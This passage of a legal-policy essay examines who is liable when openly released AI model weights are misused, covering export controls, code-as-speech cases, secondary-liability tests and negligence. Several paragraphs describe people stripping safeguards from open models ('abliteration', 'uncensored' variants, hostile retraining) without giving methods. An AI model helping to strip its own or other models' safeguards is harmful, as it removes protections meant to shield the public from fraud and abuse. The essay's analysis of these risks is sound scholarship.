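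The policy changed under the next administration. In April 2025, the CFTC's acting chair, Caroline Pham, told staff to follow the Blanche memo, in which Blanche had told prosecutors not to charge unwitting violations of regulations. Ooki's founders might have escaped charges under that policy because, although Kistner clearly wanted to avoid regulation, on the call he was talking about rules that lawmakers were still considering. A later commission can reverse the policy, and private plaintiffs can still bring suits like those over bZx and Lido.

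### Finding someone who can pay

In any leaderless project that runs a business, spreading control among more people can make more people liable. The risk is much smaller for volunteers who only publish code together, because a partnership must be a business run for profit. The risk grows if the group charges fees, keeps a treasury and lets its members vote on how to spend it.

Even if token holders are liable, a plaintiff may be unable to make them pay. A blockchain shows which addresses hold and vote tokens, but not who owns those addresses. A particular court may also lack jurisdiction over a partner whose identity is known. Burns dismissed the users' claim against Bean, who lived in Georgia, because they had not shown that he had enough connection with California, but allowed them to try again. Orrick doubted that the CFTC could make individual holders pay a penalty it had won against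 the DAO. The remaining source of payment is the DAO's treasury, which the holders control by voting.

Plaintiffs therefore tend to sue founders and investment firms, which are easier to find and have money. If the *Sarcuni* users won, a firm with 2% of the tokens could owe them the full $1.7 million and would then have to track down thousands of anonymous partners to recover the rest.

Regulators who want to stop a protocol, rather than collect money, can target its website. Orrick thought removing Ooki's site might be the only way to give his order any effect. Removing the site would keep out most ordinary customers, but the smart contracts would stay on the blockchain, where anyone with the skill could still use them.

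## Can the law restrict publishing software in the first place?

Orders like the one against Ooki DAO come too late to withdraw software already in circulation. A government can act earlier by restricting its release. In the United States, the main way to do this is export control, which requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.

If a programmer in Ohio emails a controlled program to a colleague in Berlin without a licence, the programmer has broken export rules even if the colleague never opens the file. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. If the program needs no licence, the email doesn't break those rules even if a thief in Berlin later uses the program, although a victim might still sue the programmer for negligence.

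Export controls are hard to apply to online publishing because a public web page can be read in any country. In the 1990s, the US government treated posting encryption software online as an export, and several programmers challenged this in court.

### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department regulated most encryption software as a munition. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. Prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, before closing the case in 1996 without charging him.

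Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle, less than four printed pages long, to show how easily someone could build encryption from a hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program and even a paper describing the method, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

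Bernstein sued in 1995. The following year, Judge Marilyn Patel became the first to treat source code as speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. A computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros.

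In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers, who said they used source code to express ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that a little "direct functionality" could not remove the protection the code would otherwise have as expression.

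The licensing procedure also mattered because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they speak. Officials could refuse permission whenever they thought publication would harm national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher called her holding narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion about object code.

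Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that most people wanted encryption code for what it did, and that a few keystrokes could turn it into a working program. He was probably right about why most people downloaded such code, but the government had offered no evidence of it, while Bernstein had offered a great deal about how cryptographers communicate.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but required a licence to export the same chapter electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code can do affects how far the government may regulate it.

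The court chose a test called intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest, that the harm is real, and that the restriction will reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". National security might justify controls on encryption under this test, but the evidence before the court did not settle whether it did.

### How the disputes ended

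Neither professor got a final ruling. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to Patel. She ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The Sixth Circuit also sent Junger's case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules. Camp recounts in *Code as Speech* that a third case, brought by the engineer Phil Karn, went back to a lower court because of a change in the law.

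The *Bernstein* opinion, which programmers often cite for the idea that code is speech, was withdrawn and is not binding. *Junger* is still a precedent in the Sixth Circuit, but it covers only source code and did not decide whether the government could require a licence. The Supreme Court has never ruled on either question.

The new rules, which took effect in January 2000, let people post encryption source code without waiting for a licence if they emailed the web address to the government. The lawsuits were one reason for the change. American software companies had also been losing sales to foreign rivals that offered strong encryption. By 2016 the exception covered object code made from the public source code as well, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technology and software* (2016). (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export control.)

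### The publication exclusion

Most other public software needs no special exception. The publication exclusion in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* removes unclassified software or technology from the Commerce Department's export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Libraries, open conferences, public websites and subscriptions that anyone can buy all count.

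The exclusion does not depend on how dangerous the software is or who is likely to use it. A developer who posts a hacking tool publicly may therefore need no export licence, while one who sends the same tool to five trusted researchers abroad and forbids them to share it may need one. This is odd, because the second developer has been more careful. There are two reasons for the exclusion. Licensing each shipment of a program achieves little once everyone has it, and the exclusion keeps officials from deciding what scientists may publish. But the first reason is weak when the developer has not yet released the program, since it becomes public only because the developer chooses to post it.

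The government has made two exceptions to the exclusion, and the one for encryption is milder. Published encryption software stays under the export rules until its source code meets certain conditions. Since 2021, ordinary encryption code has met them without any notice to the government. If the code uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly meaning secret or proprietary methods that no recognized standards body has approved, developers still have to email its location to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, but they don't need approval before publishing.

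The second exception covers online files for making firearms. In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted designs for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department ordered the company to take them down, the company sued, and they settled in 2018. The Commerce Department then wrote its own rule, which took effect in 2020.

Under that rule, a file posted online stays under export control if it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool that will make a gun or its frame or receiver. Books explaining how pistols work can still circulate freely, and so, in general, can drawings that a person would have to turn into machine instructions. The exception is narrow because it targets files that leave the user little to do. But another program can often convert a design file in minutes, so the protection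 the rule gives depends on how much conversion officials will disregard when deciding whether a file is "ready for insertion".

The Commerce Department's rule on gun files is the nearest existing model for a rule on dangerous AI weights. It shows that the department can keep the exclusion for nearly all published software and remove one kind of file from it, without waiting for anyone to commit a crime. But gun files were fairly easy to identify because each one is used to make a particular object, whereas a general-purpose model has no such single use.

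### Security researchers and intrusion software

A badly written legal definition can restrict the people who protect computers as well as those who attack them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2013, its members agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to extract data or take control. They were mainly worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

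The agreed text controlled the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. That technology could include a researcher's detailed account of how to exploit a flaw. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the agreement, and researchers objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a bug, or to discuss one with a colleague from another country. HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year, citing the legal complexity.

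The publication exclusion would not have solved this problem, because researchers usually tell the software maker about a flaw privately, so that it can release a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. Exempting only public disclosure from the licence requirement would have favored the more dangerous way of sharing the same information.

The department dropped its proposal and reopened talks with the other countries, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules that followed in 2021 also allow most other exports of these tools without an individual licence, but restrict sales to certain governments and exports to people who the seller knows, or has reason to know, will use them to break into computers without permission. That last restriction depends on the seller's knowledge, which is not usually a factor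 in this body of law. It seems a sensible way to regulate goods that defenders and attackers both need, although it does little about tools that their authors post publicly.

### Model weights in the American rules

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last days, the Commerce Department put AI model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sending them abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for some companies based in allied countries.

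The rule did not restrict published weights. No openly released model was known to have passed the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest at the time, had used about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in training. The department also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. A company that published a more powerful model could therefore loosen the controls on its competitors' closed models.

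The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The threshold would have become outdated anyway. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Counting operations was attractive because a company knows the number before release, whereas nobody can fully list what a model can do. But better training methods have made the count a poor guide to ability.

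According to the eCFR, the publication exclusion still had only two exceptions as of 13 August 2026, for encryption and gun files. Posting ordinary unclassified weights therefore did not require an export licence under the exclusion, however capable the model was. The exclusion does not determine whether a safety statute imposes other duties on the developer.

American officials have instead concentrated on particular Chinese companies. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. It added Zhipu AI, the Beijing laboratory now known as Z.AI, in January 2025. In December 2025, Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its own list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. That list mainly restricts defense contracting.

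Neither list restricts open weights much. The export rules don't cover published American models, so a company on the Entity List can download them like anyone else. The listing also doesn't stop Americans from downloading that company's own models. Z.AI kept publishing weights after it was added to the list, and people in the United States kept using them.

Stopping those downloads would require a rule about imports or use. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology from China. The president might try sanctions, but since 1988 the main sanctions statute has barred the use of its emergency powers to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". Judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. No court has decided whether the limit covers model weights.

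### China's draft controls

China has also proposed controls on exporting AI. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Chan (2026) covers the same announcement in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, but the title is premature because the ministry was still taking comments, which closed on 15 November.

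The proposed rules would ban companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, or of agents that serve national defense, core government work or key information infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Other technologies would need a licence. The draft covers a company that deploys a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that keeps the weights in China and lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

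The draft has an exemption for open models much like the American one. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be outside the controls, and exports of other open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The draft therefore seems to treat the first release of a restricted model differently from later copying. DeepSeek could keep distributing weights that are already public, but might need a licence before publishing a new model containing technology on the list. In the United States, by contrast, the act of publishing the weights takes them outside the export rules.

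The Chinese approach avoids the circular reasoning behind the American exclusion, because a developer cannot escape the controls just by posting the file. It also gives officials a chance to stop a model that nobody could recall later. But officials could also delay a release for commercial or political reasons, and the ministry has not yet explained how simplified licensing would work. AsiaOne reports that Chinese authorities had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Companies had to start registering certain transfers the day the ministry published the draft, before the list was final.

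### Are weights speech?

An American rule like China's would face a First Amendment challenge. The most useful recent precedent comes from Defense Distributed's fight with New Jersey. In 2018 the state made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the law applied even if the sender was in another state. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the legislature passed the law after New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter.

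In February 2026, the Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's argument that all code is speech in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys, if anything. Code is not covered just because it can teach someone something, since robbing a bank can also teach bank robbery, an example Krause borrowed from the law professor Orin Kerr.

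The company lost because its complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files communicated, and it declined to add more detail when invited to. The court therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the decision still improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the court accepted that some code counts as speech.

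Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, saying that the appeals courts now disagree. They do disagree about *Junger*. Krause rejected its comparison of code to musical scores because a score has no purely functional use. *Bernstein* is easier to reconcile with her approach, since Fletcher relied on evidence about how cryptographers used their code. Defense Distributed filed its petition on 10 August (Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026), and the justices then ordered the state to respond by 26 October. If they take the case, they could decide for the whole country when code counts as speech.

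Under Krause's test, model weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program, Snuffle. A person wrote Snuffle line by line, and another cryptographer could read it and understand the idea. A computer sets a model's weights during training, and nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what their maker had in mind. Most people download weights to run the model. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as tools that pilots rely on, like a compass, and weights seem closer to such a chart than to an essay.

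Researchers communicate by sharing model weights, which they use to compare versions, check one another's results, and study how a model works. In *Corley*, the case about the DVD-decryption program, the Second Circuit treated even object code as speech when one programmer shared it with another. A laboratory that published weights alongside a research paper, and brought evidence that other scientists studied them, would have a reasonable argument that the release was speech. Someone who uploaded a model adapted for fraud, with no explanation, would have a much weaker one. Both files may contain the same kind of numbers, so a court would have to judge the release and its audience rather than the format.

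A model's ability to write complicates the matter further. If a government restricted weights because the model could break into computers by itself, it could say it was regulating what the software does, as the law in *Corley* did. Restricting them because the model could explain how to make a poison would look more like censoring the explanation, and a court would probably examine that rule more closely. Even then, the weights would not necessarily be the developer's speech, since the developer may never have written or even seen the explanation.

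A court can treat software as speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing it, as the court in *Corley* did with the ban on distributing the decryption program. A licensing rule for weights would have a better chance than the one Bernstein challenged if it gave officials clear criteria and a firm deadline, and let a court promptly review any refusal. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would also have to show that the rule would reduce a real harm, which is easiest for a model far ahead of anything already public. If people can download a comparable Chinese model, requiring a licence for the American one may do little to keep the capability from criminals.

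## How do these tests apply to openly released model weights?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use the model, cut off users, or fix or recall downloaded copies, and other people can remove the model's safeguards. *Sony*, *Taamneh* and *Van Loon* involved other technologies, but some of their rules still apply to a release of weights, while others are useful only as analogies.

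A developer that runs the model on its own service keeps those powers, and a government can make it use them. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026), Constantin recounts how the US government pulled Fable 5, which Anthropic offered through its own service, in June 2026. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the model.

Some developers release a model in stages. In August 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model first. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access on a lasting basis by requiring organizations to register before using their models most capable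 of hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still act on them, but the delay gave Z.AI no additional control over the weights once it had posted them.

### The tests in turn

Suppose a developer posts a general-purpose model on a public website and does nothing more.

| Test | Result for this developer | How firm the result is |
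|---|---|---|
| Substantial lawful use | The model passes easily, because people use it to write code, translate and summarize. | Firm for contributory copyright claims (*Sony*, *Cox*). In other fields lawful uses are evidence in the developer's favor, but not a complete defense. |
| Inducement | Posting a file does not encourage any particular crime. Advertisements or internal messages could change the result, as in *Grokster*. | Firm in copyright. Criminal law also punishes people who induce a crime, so the comparison there is close. |
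| Tailoring to a wrongful purpose | A general model has no single purpose, lawful or unlawful. | Firm in copyright (*Cox*). In other fields it matters mainly if a statute bans that kind of tool. |
| Culpable participation | The developer treats criminals like everyone else and knows of no particular crime. | Fairly firm for federal aiding-and-abetting claims (*Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson*), but unsettled for a very dangerous model. |
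| Custody or continuing control | The developer cannot supervise users and holds nothing that belongs to them. | Fairly firm for vicarious copyright liability. The Treasury's custody guidance concerns money, so it is only an analogy. |
| Property test for code | Somebody can own or delete each copy of the weights, so they differ from the Tornado Cash pools. | A weak analogy. *Van Loon* interpreted one sanctions statute. |
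| Publication | Posting unclassified weights needs no licence under the American export rules. | Firm until the government changes the rules. It does not settle who answers for later harm. |

Lawyers mostly agree about the copyright tests. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, expects *Cox* to limit secondary claims against companies whose models can generate infringing material. Arnold & Porter, in an advisory on Mondaq, reaches the same conclusion for a provider that does not market, design or steer its tool toward infringement. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Broadband Breakfast, in *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026), that the decision reaffirmed an old principle about general-purpose tools. However, most worries about open weights concern hacking, fraud, weapons and abuse images, and *Cox* does not bind courts in those cases.

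For such harms, the test of culpable participation matters more. A developer whose model reaches millions of people can be almost certain that some of them are criminals. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Justice Sotomayor explained that certainty can sometimes stand in for intent, as when someone hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it. That person is certain about one recipient, whereas the manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* had only general knowledge. A developer who posts weights knows even less about who receives them.

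A developer's lack of control over released weights helps it less if it keeps supporting the model. Nobody could change the Tornado Cash pools, but Roman Storm's prosecutors relied on the website and updates that he kept paying for. If a model developer publishes new versions, runs a download page and answers users' questions, a court can likewise judge each of those acts separately.

Of these precedents, *Van Loon* applies least well to model weights. It concerned a single set of pools on a public ledger that nobody could stop. Weights exist as many separate files, and whoever holds a copy can delete it or refuse to share it. The developer may also keep legal rights. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.AI's licence requires very large hosting companies to pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use. If the Treasury sanctioned a foreign developer with a similar licence, it could argue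 that the developer still had an interest in the model. The developer's side would probably invoke the statute's protection for informational materials.

### A general model with a use policy

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general-purpose model, Heron, with a policy that forbids fraud. A year later a stranger uses a downloaded copy to write emails that trick people into giving up their bank passwords.

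The company is in a good position under the tests in the table. It has not encouraged the fraud, Heron has many lawful uses, and nobody at the company knew about the stranger. The policy helps a little, since forbidding fraud makes it harder to argue that the company wanted it. The majority in *Cox* noted that Cox's contract with subscribers prohibited infringement, but relied more on the warnings and suspensions.

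But a usage policy is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people had used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that such licences cannot work worldwide as ordinary open-source licences do, because copyright law does not clearly cover weights. The same study warns of a "false sense of security" among developers who assume that users are complying. If internal messages showed that the company regarded its policy as only for show, the policy would do the company more harm than good, as Storm's block on sanctioned addresses did for him.

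*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that people who want the Swiss model must go through a gated download that records their agreement to its use policy. The paper describes the project's practices but makes "no claim about their legal sufficiency." This kind of gate mostly records a promise. If the developer also asked applicants what they planned to do, and a staff member approved someone who had described a fraud, the developer would know about a particular wrongdoer before supplying the model. That would be much closer to the morphine sales in *Direct Sales* than to *Taamneh*. Developers should therefore probably not collect answers that nobody will read.

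The company's main remaining legal risks are being sued for releasing Heron carelessly and breaching any duties imposed by a safety statute. The carelessness claim does not depend on any of these tests.

### The same model, altered and advertised for fraud

Suppose another firm downloads Heron, trains it further on successful scam emails, and sells the result as a model that "never refuses" and writes emails that get past spam filters.

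The seller is in much the same position as Grokster because its advertising encourages an unlawful use. If a customer follows the advice, prosecutors can charge the seller with aiding and abetting the fraud under the federal aiding-and-abetting statute. *Cox* would apply directly only if the advertised use were copyright infringement, as with a model sold for making pictures of Disney characters.

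It is harder to say whether the altered model is tailored to a wrongful purpose. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn't Stop It* gives the example of a technology whose only purpose is to obtain newly released films without permission. A retrained model rarely has only one purpose, because it can still do ordinary tasks such as writing cover letters. On a literal reading of *Cox*, it therefore has substantial lawful use and passes the test. A judge could avoid this result by looking only at what the seller added, as Judge Tigar did with NVIDIA's download scripts. That would be easy if the seller distributed the results of the additional training as a separate file to load on top of Heron, and harder if it had merged them with Heron into one set of weights.

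Sellers who advertise crime are an easy case, but most altered models aren't advertised that way. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly altered to remove safeguards. Users can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (abliteration is a method of removing refusals). Some people want these models for crime, and Casper reports that offenders favor open models for making sexual images of children. Others want a model that will discuss a hacking technique with a security tester or write a violent scene in a novel. Grokster failed to build filters. Deliberately removing safeguards seems worse, but it still doesn't show what the person who removed them wanted users to do.

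Heron's original developer is further removed from the fraud. It did not write the advertisement or choose the training material, and it could not have stopped the sale. It would lose much of that protection if it had helped the seller, knowing what the product was for, which is roughly what the government alleges about EZ Lynk and its emissions software. Otherwise, the main argument against the developer is that it should have expected someone to do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, explains why that expectation is reasonable. One skilled team can remove a safeguard and post the result, so ordinary users don't need to know how. The framework therefore advises developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced person could get it to do, and to disregard its refusals at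 release. This argument is about whether the developer took enough care, and doesn't show that it intended the fraud.

### A developer that also sells access

Suppose instead that the company also runs Heron on its own servers and charges customers by usage. Its staff discover that one customer is sending thousands of messages to pensioners while posing as their bank.

The company can see this customer and close the account. If it keeps the account open, *Taamneh* protects it less, because the company now knows about a particular fraud and is supplying it every day. Sotomayor objected that under the majority's rule in *Cox*, an internet provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that a rival cut him off for years of piracy. The Supreme Court has left open whether a seller in a fraud case is liable if it knows about the fraud and doesn't care, so a company that keeps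 serving this customer risks becoming the test case.

Charging by use also matters in copyright. Cox charged a flat fee, but a company that earns more from each infringing picture, and could refuse to generate it, looks like the market owner who takes a cut of each bootleg sale.

The company can learn from its paying customers how people misuse the model, but not who is misusing the downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues recommend treating abuse on hosted services as an indirect sign of what is probably happening with downloaded models. This is good safety practice, and it also creates a record of what the company knew. The record cannot make last year's release criminal, but it could matter a great deal to a claim that the company was careless when it published Heron 2.

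The banned customer then downloads the weights and continues the fraud. As with Storm's block, the ban leaves another means of access that the company cannot close. The company should still avoid telling the public that it has stopped the fraud, and its support staff should certainly not help the customer set up his copy.

A company that never sells access learns almost nothing about misuse, so it avoids most of these problems. A gun manufacturer that never traces its guns is legally safer for the same reason.

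### Where the comparison with a video recorder breaks down

Unlike a Betamax, which copies films but teaches its user nothing, a model can explain a procedure, find the mistake in a failed attempt and write the missing code. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A high test score doesn't show that someone could build a working weapon with the model's help. But Özcan and colleagues report broad agreement that future models will probably give motivated people of average expertise significant help with both pathogens and cyberattacks.

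The *Sony* test doesn't account for how dangerous a product's misuse could be. It depends on whether the product has substantial lawful uses, and a model that could teach someone to make a pathogen also has millions of lawful uses. *Taamneh* can better account for the danger because it uses a sliding scale and left open the possibility of liability for suppliers of very dangerous goods. A developer who relies on these cases should therefore worry more about whether it culpably participated in the misuse than about whether its model has substantial lawful uses. However, even extensive help doesn't create liability without some guilty knowledge.

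Developers can reply that a release should be compared with what people could already get. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models performed about as well as gpt-oss on the same questions, so one more release may have added little. This is a good reply for the second developer to reach a given level of capability, but the first can't use it. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases that each looked acceptable.

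Releasing weights also differs from selling a product because the developer cannot later stop their distribution. Sony could have stopped selling recorders once it learned something alarming, even if it could not easily recover those already sold. A developer who learns something similar after release can take down its own download page, but other people will keep sharing copies. What the developer knew and did before release therefore matters more than it did for Sony.

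A developer controls a lot before it releases the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing and trained versions of it to do malicious things. OpenAI released the model after deciding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. People have since made hundreds of versions without the safeguards. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. Casper puts the improvement at about tenfold, but says that current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is not many.

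If a developer released weights knowing that there was a considerable chance of a particular crime, a Dutch prosecutor could count the decision to give up control against them, much as the court did with Alexey Pertsev. In the United States, the irreversibility of a release matters more in a negligence claim than in any test of intent. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence claims can cover open releases.

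### The dispute over who should have control

In July 2026, reports that American officials might restrict the use of Chinese open models set off a public argument about these features. Nvidia organized an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It first appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. A later copy also lists OpenAI and Google.

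The letter acknowledges that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models have their own dangers, because someone can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and a few companies become single points of failure. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Supporters quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* go further and regard the absence of a controlling company as the main attraction.

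These are decent reasons to allow open releases, but they have little bearing on who should pay when one causes harm. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for most products, but by the time harm from openly released weights has been demonstrated, it is too late to withdraw the model.

Anthropic did not sign. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried that a developer can't withdraw released weights and finds it very hard to monitor their use or keep guardrails on them. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access necessarily favors defenders. In biology, he thought an attacker with a capable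 model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense could take years to deploy.

Masnick, in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), was unimpressed and noted that Anthropic has never released open weights itself. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that burden its open competitors, and Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run their own models, has the opposite interest. Neither interest makes the arguments wrong. Amodei describes the irreversibility of release accurately, and the letter concedes most of his point. The disagreement over attackers and defenders is factual, and testing models before release would at least produce some evidence.

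In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. Model developers control training, testing and release. Hosting sites control what they check and display, product builders control what data and tools a system can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Drupal is not responsible for a fraudulent website built with its code, he writes, but its security team is responsible for how it handles a reported flaw. He would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he expected one to.

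I think this is the most useful of the three positions for a court or legislature, because it recognizes that the user is not the only person who made a choice, without holding the developer responsible for everything that follows. But it is a proposal, and American law follows it only in part. Cox, for example, could have disconnected its subscribers and was not liable for declining to. Buytaert's examples also fit some suppliers better than others. He mentions that in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. A company running a model on its own servers is in roughly the bartender's position, since it can see what the customer is doing and refuse the next request, but a developer who posts weights for anyone to download can do neither.

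## Can victims sue when open weights are misused?

Victims can sue, and negligence is usually their best claim because they don't have to prove that the developer wanted the crime or knew the criminal. But no court seems to have ruled yet on whether a developer is liable for what a stranger did with downloaded weights, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from cases about anthrax, fertilizer and motel swimming pools. The early tort suits that Ramakrishnan lists are against companies such as Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, over chatbots the companies ran themselves.

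Suppose someone uses a downloaded copy of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, to break into the computers of a town's waterworks. A pump fails and the water ruins a bakery. Nobody can find the attacker, so the baker sues the company that published Heron, claiming the release was careless.

### Does the developer owe the baker a duty?

Under the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care. Physical harm includes property damage, so the rule covers the bakery.

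The duty of care may not cover a pensioner who lost her savings to scam emails written by a model. Negligence law requires people to guard against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so she might have no claim however careless the release was. This limit is serious because fraud and fake sexual images are among the most common misuses of open models. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cover AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. This might not help the pensioner, since a human swindler used the model as a writing tool.

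Courts also make exceptions for ordinary products. A car dealer has no duty to check that customers have driving licences, even though some will obviously drive badly. The *Restatement* says it would be "troublesome" to send juries every claim that a shop should have screened its customers, and it mentions gun shops as well as car dealers. California judges also consider how liability would affect the wider community, which was part of the reason the state's supreme court held in 2023 that employers owed no duty to family members who caught Covid from workers.

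Heron's developer would say that its model is like a car. Ramakrishnan has some sympathy for this, and suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many misuse claims early. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. He thinks it highly implausible that either developer should be liable just for releasing the model. But he calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He doesn't say where to draw the line, and most real cases will probably fall between these two positions.

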